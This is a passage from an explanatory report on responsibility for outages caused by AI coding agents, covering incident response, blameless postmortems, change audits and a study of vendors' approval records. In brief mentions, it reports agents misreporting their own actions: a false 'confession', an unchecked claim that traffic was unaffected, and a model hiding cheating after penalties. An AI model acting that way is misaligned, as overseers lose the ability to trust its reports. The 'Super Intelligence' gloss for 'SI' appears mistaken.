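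It is unclear whether outages had become more common. Downdetector, which collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million from the US in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But Walker also reports that Downdetector recorded only three major outages over the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

### Outages per change

Nobody seems to have published the figure that would settle the matter, which is the number of outages per deployed change, broken down by who wrote the change and how anyone checked it. It would also have to compare similar changes. In this invented example, a company gives its agents mostly routine work:

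| | People: changes | People: outages | Agents: changes | Agents: outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 9,000 | 63 (0.7%) |
| Network and database changes | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 1,000 | 60 (6%) |
| All changes | 2,000 | 45 (2.25%) | 10,000 | 123 (1.23%) |

Agents do worse than people at each kind of work, but neither the number of outages nor the overall failure rate shows this. A journalist could correctly report that agents cause almost three times as many outages as people, and the company could correctly reply that agents' changes fail only about half as often overall.

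The company would then have to split each group again by how the changes were reviewed: not at all, by automated checks only, by a person only, or by both. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether agents write worse code or people check agents' code less. It should also record how long each outage lasted and how many customers it affected, because one deleted database can matter more than 50 brief interruptions.

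Large companies already hold most of this information in their pull requests, deployment logs and postmortems. The main gap is a record of which changes agents helped write. Much agent work on GitHub is undisclosed, so a company would need its tools to record an agent's part automatically. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the outage rate from 1 to 1.5 percent, it would also have to compare about 7,700 changes by agents with as many by people. That is too many for a small firm but not for Amazon. After the Cost Explorer interruption, Amazon said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, and it could publish the rates behind that statement.

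If agents' changes failed no more often than similar human changes under the same review, a company would have little reason to require extra approval for them. It would do better to limit the size and number of changes, whoever writes them. If agents' changes failed more often only when nobody had reviewed them, the company would need to defend its decision to skip review more than its decision to use an agent.

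## How responsibility is handled during and after an outage

When a company's checkout page goes down, someone has to get it working again, and later someone has to find out why it failed. Engineers had methods for both jobs long before coding agents existed, and those methods already divide much of the responsibility.

### Roles during an incident

If an alert turns out to be serious, the on-call engineer declares an incident and several people take on fixed roles. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book about running large systems, adapts these roles from the Incident Command System, which American emergency services use.

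The incident commander tracks the whole incident, assigns the work, and holds every role that nobody else has taken. An operations lead works on the repair. A communications lead updates managers and customers so that the people making the repair don't have to. The service owner is the person or team normally in charge of the service, including its alerts and upkeep. Small companies often combine these roles, and Alexey Grigorev held all of them on the night he lost his database.

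During an incident, only the operations team should change the system. Google explains why with an invented outage in which an engineer, Mary, is trying to revive a failing service. A colleague phones Malcolm for help, and he deploys a change without telling Mary, which Google calls "freelancing". He feels certain the change will work, but the remaining servers restart with it and then fail.

Coding agents can also make uncoordinated changes during an outage. An agent that someone started beforehand may still be making changes, and an engineer trying to help may ask another agent to try a fix. The incident commander therefore needs to know which agents are running and how to stop them. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe an emergency control at Google that pauses all agent activity in production and blocks new actions.

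Responding to an outage doesn't make anyone responsible for the change that caused it. An on-call engineer answers for how they handled the alert, for example whether they asked for help in time, and answers for the change only if they also made or approved it.

### Why restoring service comes first

An engineer facing a major outage may want to find the cause immediately. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells them to "Ignore that instinct!" and first get the system working as well as it can. Trainee pilots similarly learn to keep flying the plane before working out what is wrong with it. A team that can send customers to a healthy data centre in five minutes shouldn't make them wait an hour while it investigates the broken one.

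Looking for someone to blame during an outage can slow the repair. The engineer who approved the change may know the most about it, and will speak less freely if the first question is why they approved it.

The team may not know whether anyone made a mistake. The company incident.io, which sells incident management software, points out in *Breach or bad deploy?* (2026) that the first hour of a response probably looks the same whether the cause is a faulty change or an attack.

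A repair can destroy evidence, so Google advises engineers to save logs as they go. After a failed Terraform run, the team should also copy the plan and the state file before anyone applies a fix. If an agent was involved, the team should save its session, because the AI company may not keep it for long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers could arrange for it to store nothing.

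### What is different when an agent made the change

In Google's example, Mary phones Josephine, who wrote most of the code for the failing service. If an AI agent had written the code, Josephine might only have requested or approved it. She could explain what she wanted, but she might know little more than Mary about how the code works.

The agent's command may also be logged under the name of the developer whose credentials it used, who then has to explain a command they have never seen. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want every agent to have its own identity and a permanent record of its actions. That would protect engineers from blame for an agent's commands and prevent them from passing off their own commands as the agent's.

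Investigators can ask the agent why it acted, but its answer may be wrong, as the "confession" at PocketOS showed. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. Ezell and colleagues consider this a useful record but caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Investigators do better to treat the reasoning as a lead. For example, if the agent wrote that it had checked the list of network addresses, the log should show whether it opened that list.

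Reversing the change may be harder as well. If agents have merged 30 other changes since the faulty one, restoring the earlier version would remove all 30, perhaps including a security fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend switches that turn off one feature at a time, and AI-written patches that correct the fault without undoing the other changes. But nobody has much time to understand a patch written during an outage.

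Finally, the agent may change before the review ends. Vanessa Huerta Granda, who manages resilience engineering at the lender Enova, raised this problem in the announcement of her November talk *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (QCon San Francisco, 2026). The maker may have updated the model, or the company may have given the agent new tools and permissions. Unless someone recorded the exact version and settings, investigators could end up testing an agent that behaves differently from the one involved in the outage.

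### Where language models help, and where they mislead

Alex Palcuie works on the team that keeps Anthropic's Claude running. In March 2026 he gave a talk in London, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, about using Claude to investigate outages, including some of Claude's own. He answers no, although he now often turns to Claude before his monitoring dashboards.

Palcuie considers language models "superhuman" at gathering information. On New Year's Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 was returning a growing number of server errors, and he asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds it traced the errors to the code that processes images. It then found that about 200 accounts were sending requests with exactly 22 images each, and that these belonged to a group of about 4,000 accounts created in the same way. The other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would otherwise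 have reported an ordinary bug and not called in the team that deals with account abuse.

Interpreting the information is harder. While Claude writes a reply, the servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new piece of text. When they lose that cache, they have to reprocess many prompts at once. On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double at the moment the errors appear. The lost cache caused this jump, and the team needed to repair the cache. Every time Palcuie showed Claude the pattern, it wrongly concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers.

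Palcuie had corrected this mistake six or seven times. He says a written instruction can prevent it, but not the many similar mistakes that nobody has written down. He also thinks a new colleague would believe the explanation straight away.

A wrong diagnosis can also lead investigators to question the wrong people about responsibility. If they attribute an outage to increased demand when the cache failed, they may question whoever plans capacity instead of asking what broke the cache and who maintains it.

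One way to test a suspected cause is to reverse it. Palcuie likes to give Claude the time of an outage and ask what changed around then. Claude usually finds a few candidates, even if it says it has found the cause. If one is easy to undo, the team can undo it and see whether the errors stop. In a simple case Anthropic describes, this kind of question led Claude to find that about 44 tests had stopped running when someone switched on a feature that morning. According to InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026), Atlassian's system produces a ranked list of possible causes, which at least reminds engineers that the top answer may be wrong.

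These tools seem to save time. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving on-call engineers an AI-written hypothesis cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10 percent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit another tool, which assembles the relevant graphs and runs automatic checks, with cutting that time by about 44 percent in the incidents it supports. They also describe a case in which Google's agent misdiagnosed an incident and failed to fix it. Google lets that agent act alone in minor incidents, but a person must approve its critical operations.

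Palcuie also has Claude draft postmortems from chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude is good at assembling the timeline, but it settles on a single cause too quickly and lacks background, such as why the team never tested its backup database. His team tells Claude to leave a note for a human wherever it is unsure, and treats the document as unofficial until someone has resolved every note. Otherwise, he warns, a readable but mistaken account can spread through the company, and a later model may learn from it.

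### The blameless postmortem

John Allspaw described the blameless postmortem in 2012, when he worked at Etsy, an online marketplace. He later reposted the text as *Learning from Failure at Etsy* on his blog, Kitchen Soap. In such a postmortem, engineers who contributed to an accident can describe in detail, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, and what they saw, expected, and assumed.

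Allspaw argues that an engineer who expects a reprimand will leave out details. Managers then know less about how people really work, so they miss the conditions that led to the accident, and it happens again. He assumes the action made sense to the engineer at the time, and wants to know why. If someone approved a bad plan in two minutes, whoever reviews the outage should ask why two minutes seemed like enough.

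Allspaw says engineers remain responsible in a blameless postmortem, despite the name. At Etsy, they are still "very much on the hook" for making the company safer, and he wants them closely involved in planning the repairs because they know their own mistake best. The process thus requires them to explain what happened without blaming them for it. It can still have consequences in Bovens's sense, which includes rewards as well as penalties. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, another chapter of the 2016 book, describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed it immediately, and colleagues gave him two small bonuses and a round of applause.

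Google assumes in its postmortems that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. It expects a postmortem after any data loss, or after an outage that users notice and that passes a set threshold. Senior engineers check whether the draft is complete and whether its analysis of the cause is deep enough.

Every repair then needs a named owner. In *Postmortem Action Items*, Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), who worked at Google, describe leaving a repair without an owner as the surest way to leave it unfinished. If an outage affected users, at least one of the repairs must have high priority. Google completed its high-priority repairs faster on average, but those still open had been waiting almost as long as the open low-priority ones. Lunney and colleagues therefore recommend that senior managers follow the repairs too.

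The assumption of good intentions may not hold, for example if an engineer knowingly switched off a mandatory check and then lied about it. A company can investigate such conduct separately, as long as it has told people beforehand what the postmortem protects. Allspaw accepts that some behaviour is unacceptable, and wants the engineers who do the work to help define it.

### Do sanctions make people careful?

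Critics of blameless reviews can argue that people take more care when they could be punished for mistakes. This is plausible for deliberate choices, since an engineer who could lose their job for turning off a check will probably leave it on. It is less plausible for oversights, because someone who hasn't noticed a wrong address can't weigh the punishment for approving it.

Experiments with automated aids offer some evidence of how accountability affects the people who use them. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated equipment, and those who saw themselves as accountable for how they used it checked it more often and made fewer errors. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Performance differed only between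 pilots who already felt accountable and those who didn't. Perhaps conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

Imposed accountability did seem to help in another experiment. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable for their performance.

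These experiments tested whether people perform better when they feel answerable, not whether punishment works. Their results fit blameless postmortems fairly well, because those also make people explain what they did.

The evidence that withholding punishment prevents outages is no stronger. Google's later chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, bases its claim that blameless reviews make systems more reliable on the company's own experience. Google also spends heavily on testing, monitoring and backups, so it is hard to know how much the reviews contributed. In *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Chad Dickerson, Etsy's chief executive at the time, described staff emailing the whole company about their own mistakes. Staff were evidently willing to speak up, but that doesn't establish that Etsy had fewer outages as a result.

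US regulators have offered pilots a similar bargain since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and promptly reports it to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty, but deliberate violations and crimes don't qualify. Regulators evidently value the reports more than the penalties they give up.

Coding agents add another reason for caution about punishment. If a company punishes engineers more harshly when an agent wrote the faulty change, they can remove the line that discloses the agent's part. The company would then lose the information it needs to tell whether agents' changes fail more often.

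The agent itself won't keep quiet out of fear of losing its permissions, but retraining a model can create a problem similar to the one Allspaw described. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. This makes the model's written reasoning less useful to the next investigator.

### An invented outage

Suppose a company that sells train tickets wants its website to send data to a new reporting service. An engineer asks an agent to set up the connection. The reporting service uses 256 network addresses, but the agent writes a route covering a block of 65,536. The payment service has addresses in the same block, so its traffic will go to the wrong network.

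The plan lists one route to add, nothing to change and nothing to destroy. In the pull request, the agent writes that existing traffic will not be affected. A colleague reads this, sees a familiar-looking address range and approves the change after two minutes. The pipeline applies it at 14:10, and for the next 47 minutes customers can't pay.

| Time | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10–14:16 | Payments fail, but no alert goes off | 6 |
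| 14:16–14:24 | The on-call engineer checks the graphs and declares an incident | 8 |
| 14:24–14:38 | An AI assistant diagnoses heavy demand, and the team adds servers | 14 |
| 14:38–14:45 | The incident commander asks what changed, and the team finds the route | 7 |
| 14:45–14:57 | The team removes the route and payments recover | 12 |

The assistant had noticed that payment requests doubled. They doubled because customers kept trying again after their payments failed.

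When the team finds the route, they find the requester's name in the log. She was in a meeting at 14:10 and has never seen the route. The agent's session record shows that she had asked it to connect the website to the reporting service but hadn't given it the addresses. The correct list was on an internal page the agent couldn't open, so it copied a range from an old comment in the code. It never checked what else used those addresses. The approver had already handled 34 changes that day.

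The postmortem could put these questions to the people involved:

| Party | Question | Evidence needed | Fitting consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | What did you ask for, and what did you leave out? | The prompt and the session record | Gives a full account and helps write a standard request that includes addresses |
| Agent (the company's AI tools team answers for it) | Where did the address range come from? | Files opened, commands run, model version and settings | Loses the ability to propose routes until it can read the address list |
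| Approver | What did you check in two minutes, and why did that seem enough? | The review page as it appeared, and that day's workload | No punishment for an honest mistake; helps redesign the review page |
| Permission owner | Why could one approval send a route to production? | Pipeline settings, access rules and earlier warnings | Takes ownership of a rule that sends route changes to a network specialist |
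| Service owner | Why did the alert take six minutes, and why did nothing reverse the change? | Alert settings and earlier incidents | Takes ownership of a faster alert and an automatic test payment after each network change |
| Tool maker | Why could the agent state an effect it had not checked? | Product documentation, version history and similar reports | Corrects the product and warns customers; pays what the contract or the law requires |

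The incident commander also has to explain why the team added servers before it looked at recent changes. If the alert had gone off after one minute and the team had not spent 14 minutes on the wrong diagnosis, the outage would have lasted 28 minutes, 19 minutes less than it did. The approver had no part in those 19 minutes.

Different facts would justify different consequences. If the approver had secretly disabled a check to meet a deadline, the company would have grounds for discipline. If a similar route had caused an outage in March and the permission owner had ignored their assigned repair, they would deserve more blame than the approver. The requester would also deserve some blame if she had known that the agent couldn't read the address list.

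### Why "human error" and "AI error" stop too early

The company could accurately attribute the outage to human error in this postmortem, because the approver missed a wrong address range. But telling the approver to be more careful would not change the short plan and false assurance that the next approver will see, perhaps after another 34 changes. Lunney and colleagues suggest asking whether a new employee, or a sleepy engineer at four in the morning, could have made the same mistake. If so, the reviewers should ask why the system allowed it.

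"AI error" is also true, since the agent chose the range. The company might respond by switching to another model or adding an instruction to check addresses, but the agent still couldn't open the address list, one approval would still be enough, and the alert would still take six minutes. Ezell and colleagues separate an agent's mistakes from flaws in how someone built it and from the circumstances it worked in, such as missing information or excessive access. Here, the agent's mistake was choosing the wrong range, and the circumstances included a page it couldn't read and a pipeline that accepted its change after one quick approval.

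In a company that avoids blaming people, staff may be more tempted to conclude that an outage was an "AI error" because that embarrasses no colleague. This conclusion can also protect managers from questions about the permissions they granted. Hochstein predicts that agents will one day make a serious outage worse, but says he has no idea how people will respond to the agents' part in it.

An inquiry has to stop somewhere, since someone could trace the approver's workload to the budget and the budget to last year's sales. It can sensibly stop at decisions that people in the company can change, which here include who may approve a route, what the agent can read, and how soon an alert goes off. Each change needs an owner and a date, and the company should test it by sending a similar faulty route through a copy of the system.

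## What auditors and regulators accept as proof

Auditors mostly look at changes that went fine, rather than the failures companies write postmortems about, because they want to know whether the company controls all its changes. Customers, investors and card companies rely on auditors' reports, so companies tend to build their review process around the evidence an auditor will accept.

That evidence can be in order even for a bad change. An auditor who picked the route change that stopped the train-ticket company's payments for 47 minutes would find an engineer's request, a pipeline whose automated checks passed, a second person's approval and a log entry for 14:10. The change would pass unless the auditor also asked about outages.

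### How a change audit works

An auditor usually starts by picking a sample from a list of the changes a company made to production during the year. For each change, the company has to show that somebody requested it, that somebody or something tested it, that a person other than its author approved it before it went live, and that a log recorded the deployment.

An auditor who checks a sample of changes will usually catch a company that often skips approval, but can easily miss one that skips it occasionally. Suppose a company made 10,000 changes in a year, and 200 of them (2 percent) had no approval. If the auditor examines 25 at random, the chance that all 25 were approved is 0.98^25, or about 60 percent. If 10 percent of the changes had no approval, the chance would be about 7 percent.

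A bigger sample would help an auditor find missing approvals but not careless ones. The auditor could examine all 10,000 changes without learning how many approvers had read the plan.

### SOC 2, Sarbanes-Oxley and PCI DSS

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, usually for its business customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Criterion CC8.1, reproduced in *TSC 2017*, requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve its changes, including changes to infrastructure, so it covers Terraform files.

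CC8.1 doesn't specify who has to approve a change. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) lists "points of focus" under it, such as having a process to track changes before implementation and a process for emergency changes. The AICPA revised these points in 2022. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* concludes from the revision that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. But another firm, AAFCPAs (2023), stresses that points of focus are considerations, not criteria, and Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, confirms that the criteria stayed the same. A company therefore has some freedom to design its own control, and could probably let software approve certain changes if it can convince its auditor.

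The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies listed in the United States. Section 404 requires managers to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must assess them too. The act contains no rules on code review, but auditors test program changes because someone who can alter the billing system can alter the accounts. An AI agent's change to the database that records sales would be in scope, while a change to a help page usually wouldn't.

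Companies that handle card payments also have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). This industry standard is the most specific of the three. Assessors pick recent changes to the systems and trace each one back to its paperwork. If they started from the paperwork, they would miss any change that had none.

The standard also requires companies to separate roles between production and the environments where they build and test, so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". The reasons it gives are that a second person may catch an error and that two people would have to collude to hide a theft. This version was still current in June 2026, when the council asked for comments on it, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

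PCI DSS has separate rules for reviewing custom software. WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard, shows that companies may review such code manually, automatically, or both. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that in a manual review, the reviewer can't be the code's author and must know about secure coding, and management has to approve the release. A company that reviewed its code only with software would not need an independent reviewer, though it would still have to show that somebody authorised the change.

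### When the engineer who asked also approves

Separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it, is easy to apply when people write all the code. Coding agents make it harder to tell who the author is. Suppose an engineer called Priya asks an agent for a firewall rule:

| Account that wrote the change | Who approves | Names in the log | People involved |
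|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's (used by the agent) | Priya | One | One |
| The agent's own | Priya | Two | One |
| Priya's (used by the agent) | Her colleague Tom | Two | Two |
| The agent's own | A second agent | Two | One |

If the agent works under Priya's account and she approves the result, the log shows the same name twice, and any auditor would object. Priya may well catch an error in a rule she didn't write, but she also chose the task, wants it finished, and could tell the agent exactly what to write. If her approval were enough, a dishonest engineer could open the customer database to an outsider without anyone else's help. The auditor should therefore treat Priya as the author when checking that no one can make such a change alone.

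Giving the agent its own account makes the problem harder to see. The log now shows two names, so an auditor who only compares names will pass the change, although Priya is still the only person involved. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub doesn't let the person who asks Copilot's agent for a pull request approve it. GitHub says this preserves the controls that required approvals are meant to provide, but it helps only if the company has turned required approvals on.

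Some companies are too small to separate duties. The PCI Security Standards Council allows them to meet the same goal through other procedures that provide accountability, and recommends that no individual control a process from end to end without "an independent checkpoint". Alexey Grigorev was working alone when he lost his course database and had no such checkpoint, though deletion protection could have served as one.

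### When one AI writes and another approves

The two reasons for separating duties give different answers when both parties are software.

A second agent may catch errors, but it will tend to miss those that come from something both agents lack. The train-ticket company's agent took its addresses from an old comment in the code because it couldn't open the correct list. A reviewing agent with the same access might have found the same comment and concluded that the addresses were right. Giving the reviewing agent access to the list would fix this problem, but using a different company's model wouldn't.

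Whether the second agent protects against fraud depends on who controls it. If Priya can edit its instructions, she can get anything approved. If the head of security writes them and Priya can't edit them, a second person has at least set the conditions for approval, although that person never sees the code change. Supporters of automated checks want something close to this arrangement, and it makes the head of security answer for the conditions.

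All three sets of requirements predate products in which an AI approves changes, so auditors have to apply them by analogy. They usually test an automated control on only a few cases, because ordinary software treats the same input the same way every time. This is risky with a language model, which may rate the same change as low-risk one day and high-risk the next. Its maker may also update it in between. An auditor would need to test many more cases and repeat the test after each update.

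### Agents' identities and logs

Audit evidence depends on logs that show which actions an agent took. In *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that the usual arrangement, in which an agent runs commands with a user's authorisation, undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't plausibly deny it. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates it. An investigator could then see that an agent acted and who was operating it.

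They also object to long-lived keys, which work for anyone who finds them, as the agent at PocketOS did. They warn against relying too heavily on approval prompts as well. Attackers sometimes flood a person with login requests until the person taps "approve" to make them stop, and an agent that asks too often can accidentally produce the same reflex. A company might add these prompts to prove that a human authorised each action, but hundreds of reflexive approvals would be weak evidence of that.

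NIST has not yet issued guidance on logging and authorising AI agents' actions that an auditor could test against. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie each action back to a human's authorisation. It proposed studying three uses, including agents that develop and deploy software. More than 600 formal responses arrived, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offered a summary of those responses and was still inviting comments. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".

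A tamper-proof log would settle what an agent did, but it would preserve a false statement of intent as securely as a true one.

### What Farrag and Saber compared

AI toolmakers' contracts generally make the user responsible for checking the output. Farrag and Saber examined whether the products keep any record that someone checked it. They collected 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, as of 16 August 2026. The documents covered four coding agents (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and the controls that GitHub applies to any pull request, and included 18 policy documents from seven providers.

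They divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running automated checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. For each event they looked for five things, which they call dimensions. For the approval of a pull request that Copilot's agent wrote, the answers are:

| Dimension | Question | Answer for Copilot |
|---|---|---|
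| Authority | Who may do this? | Neither the agent nor the person who gave it the task |
| Execution | Who did it, and under what identity? | A different human |
| Verification | Must anyone check, and who? | A person must approve, if the company requires approvals |
| Consequence | Whom do the terms make responsible? | The user |
| Record | What remains afterwards? | An entry showing that someone submitted a review |

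The contracts can't be used for this kind of comparison because they don't address individual events. Farrag and Saber searched all 18 policy documents for words for the nine events. Words for five of the events, including review and merging, never appeared. Words for the other four appeared 70 times, but always in another sense, such as the "assignment" of a contract to another company.

### Whether a check is compulsory, and who performs it

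Farrag and Saber first tried to rank the verification rules on a single scale, from enforced to advised to absent. One of Cursor's products didn't fit, and they realised that the scale mixed up whether the work has to stop until the check happens with whether a person performs the check.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops until the check happens | A human must approve and merge what Copilot's agent wrote | Cursor's agent approves low-risk changes; automated tests must pass before merging |
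| Work can go on without it | Documentation advises users to review before merging | Cursor's Bugbot comments on every pull request |

A company's compulsory checks may all be automated, and even if it has many human reviewers, it may let changes go ahead without waiting for them. An auditor who asks only whether "review is enforced" will not find out whether a person has to review a change before it is made.

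A person may approve code with little review even when human approval is mandatory. By default, GitHub doesn't run automated workflows on an agent's pull request until someone with write access clicks a button. That person is supposed to read the code first, but the software only requires the click.

Farrag and Saber tabulated 18 mechanisms, 15 of which make the work stop, but users can turn on, turn off or be allowed to bypass 13 of those 15. For nine of the 15, the vendor doesn't state whether the mechanism is on by default, so Farrag and Saber had to infer it. They also found that when a company's rules block Copilot's agent, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the rules' bypass list. An auditor therefore has to check the settings, the bypass list and who can edit either.

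Code can also go live without being covered by the approval on record. GitHub lets a team set a pull request to merge automatically once it has met the requirements. If someone with write access, or an agent working on the same branch, adds code after the approval, the pull request still merges automatically unless the company has turned on one of two optional settings that require a new approval. The auditor would then find a genuine approval, but for a slightly different change from the one that went live.

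### An approval, but no record of checking

The study's main result is that, across all 36 combinations of four tools and nine events, the documentation never described a record that anyone had performed the check the terms require. The records show that someone wrote, approved or merged something. GitHub's audit log has an entry for each submitted review, but the documented fields don't include what the reviewer looked at, or whether they approved the change or only commented on it.

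GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who had approved it. That seems too strong, because GitHub also shows approvals on the pull request, where they normally stay, so an auditor can usually find out who approved a change. But the pull request, like these entries, doesn't show what the approver checked, so their main result stands.

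The tools also differ in whose name they put on an agent's work. Copilot's agent is listed as the author of its changes, with the human as co-author and a link to the session log. When Claude Code answers a reviewer's comment, the reply appears under the human's account, with a label in the text. An auditor who counted agents' actions by account name would include Copilot's changes but miss Claude Code's replies.

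Farrag and Saber don't blame agents for the missing record. Reviewers' approvals revealed little about what they had checked long before agents existed.

### The Cursor case

Cursor's PR Routing & Approval can also supply the approval itself. A customer sets the criteria and the highest level of risk the agent may approve. The agent rates the risk of each pull request and approves those that meet the criteria and fall within the limit. It withholds approval if one of Cursor's AI reviewers has reported a problem that needs human attention. According to Cursor's documentation, the product doesn't replace a full code review.

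If a pull request would loosen the approval policy, the agent judges it by the old policy, or leaves it to a human if no old policy exists. This guards well against fraud because Priya can't get a change through by rewriting the rules in the same request.

Software has merged routine changes for years, and many projects let a bot merge a minor version update once the tests pass. The bot follows a fixed rule, and nobody presents its approval as an opinion on the code. Cursor's agent, by contrast, assesses each change, and Cursor's documentation doesn't describe any mark that would distinguish the agent's approval from a person's. The approval may also carry a person's authority, because an automation in Cursor runs under the account of the user who configured it until the team takes it over. If an engineer set a risk limit in March, an auditor could find that engineer's name on an October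 change the engineer never saw.

Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion. Farrag and Saber don't call this a contradiction, because a customer who delegates a duty normally still has it, even when the delegate is the vendor's own product. They complain that the approval doesn't show whether the customer evaluated anything.

On 1 September 2026, GitHub followed Cursor by announcing that administrators could let Copilot's code review count as an approval. The setting is off by default.

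### What a study of documents can't settle

Farrag and Saber studied what vendors publish, not what companies do. A careful company may keep excellent records that no vendor's manual mentions. They found no lawsuit, audit or postmortem that went wrong because of a missing record, and they don't claim that the gap has harmed anyone.

The paper covers four tools, chosen for their prominence, and leaves out OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules and Amazon's Kiro. GitHub's announcement came 16 days after the paper's cut-off date, which shows how quickly such findings go out of date. Much of the argument about AI approvals relies on a single page of Cursor's documentation.

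Claims that something is missing from a large set of documents are easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber originally made eight such claims, and later readers refuted five. The claim that no record shows the checking wasn't one of the eight, but it has the same form. Further reading of the same pages did not refute it, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

Their classification of the mechanisms is more reliable. A second person, working independently and without seeing the first labels, agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for whether a check is compulsory and 0.75 for who performs it. These values are based on only 13 and 12 decisions respectively, so the true values could be much lower.

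Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. A reviewer explicitly took part in 15.4 percent of the merged ones. Another 5.5 percent showed no visible interaction, though someone may have read those carefully without leaving a comment.

### Better proof, or another form to tick

Some improvements take little effort. Farrag and Saber want platforms to distinguish approvals from comments in their logs, and to show whether an agent wrote the change, who approved it, and whether the same party did both. A company that uses Terraform could also attach each approval to a saved plan file and apply only that file, which would prove that the approver and the pipeline had the same plan.

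These records would catch Priya approving her own agent's work. They still wouldn't show whether Tom read the plan before he approved it.

A company could require Tom to write a sentence about what he checked. He might write something useful in the first week, but a month later he'll probably be pasting "checked addresses, looks fine" into every request or asking an AI to write it. An auditor might then trust the approval more than a click alone, without having any better reason to. Farrag and Saber themselves mention the objection that a compulsory record may show compliance and not judgement. Timing how long Tom has the plan open has the same weakness, since he can leave it open without reading it.

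Software teams once kept much better evidence. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* describes the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. A trained moderator led a small group through the code with a written checklist, the group recorded every defect, and the code didn't move on until someone had verified the corrections. The paper also reports that in some cases these inspections found up to 80 percent of errors before testing began. Teams moved to lighter methods because meetings were slow, and later research found that people spotted most defects while preparing alone. A company whose agents open hundreds of pull requests a week won't hold an inspection meeting for each one.

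It could do something similar for the riskiest few changes. Before approving a new route, for example, Tom might have to name the other services that use the same addresses. The pull request doesn't list them, so he would have to look them up. At the train-ticket company, he would have found the payment service. If ten of a company's 500 weekly changes are routes, spending five minutes on each would take 50 minutes a week. Tom could have an AI look up the answer, but the addresses would still have been checked.

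The best proof might come from testing the reviewers as a group with planted faults. If they caught 30 of 40 faulty plans over a year, the measured rate would be 75 percent, and the true rate would probably be between 60 and 86 percent. An auditor would learn more from those 40 plans than from 10,000 approvals, which don't show that the review process is effective. PCI DSS could accommodate this test because its stated objective for manual reviews, as WithPCI reproduces it, is a process that can't be bypassed and "is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities".

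Companies could game this test too, by planting faults that anyone would notice, so the auditor would have to choose the faults or at least inspect them. A company that learns its reviewers catch only 40 percent of planted faults also creates a record that could be used against it in a lawsuit, which may be one reason companies are reluctant to run the test.

### Boards and incident reports under DORA

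An auditor can write an unfavourable report. Financial regulators can fine people, and some of them settle in advance who will have to answer.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It makes a firm's management body, usually the board, ultimately responsible for risks from the firm's computer systems. Board members must maintain enough knowledge to understand those risks. Firms must record, test, approve and verify changes to their systems, and DORA makes no exception for changes written by AI. A firm that buys services from a technology company remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations.

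After a major incident, the firm must send its regulator three reports. The first is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. An update is due within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report giving the root cause is due within a month of the update. A bank that couldn't tell whether an engineer or an agent had run a command would have to find out quickly.

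DORA is unusually clear about who explains an outage, but the board answers collectively. Britain attaches responsibilities to individuals.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

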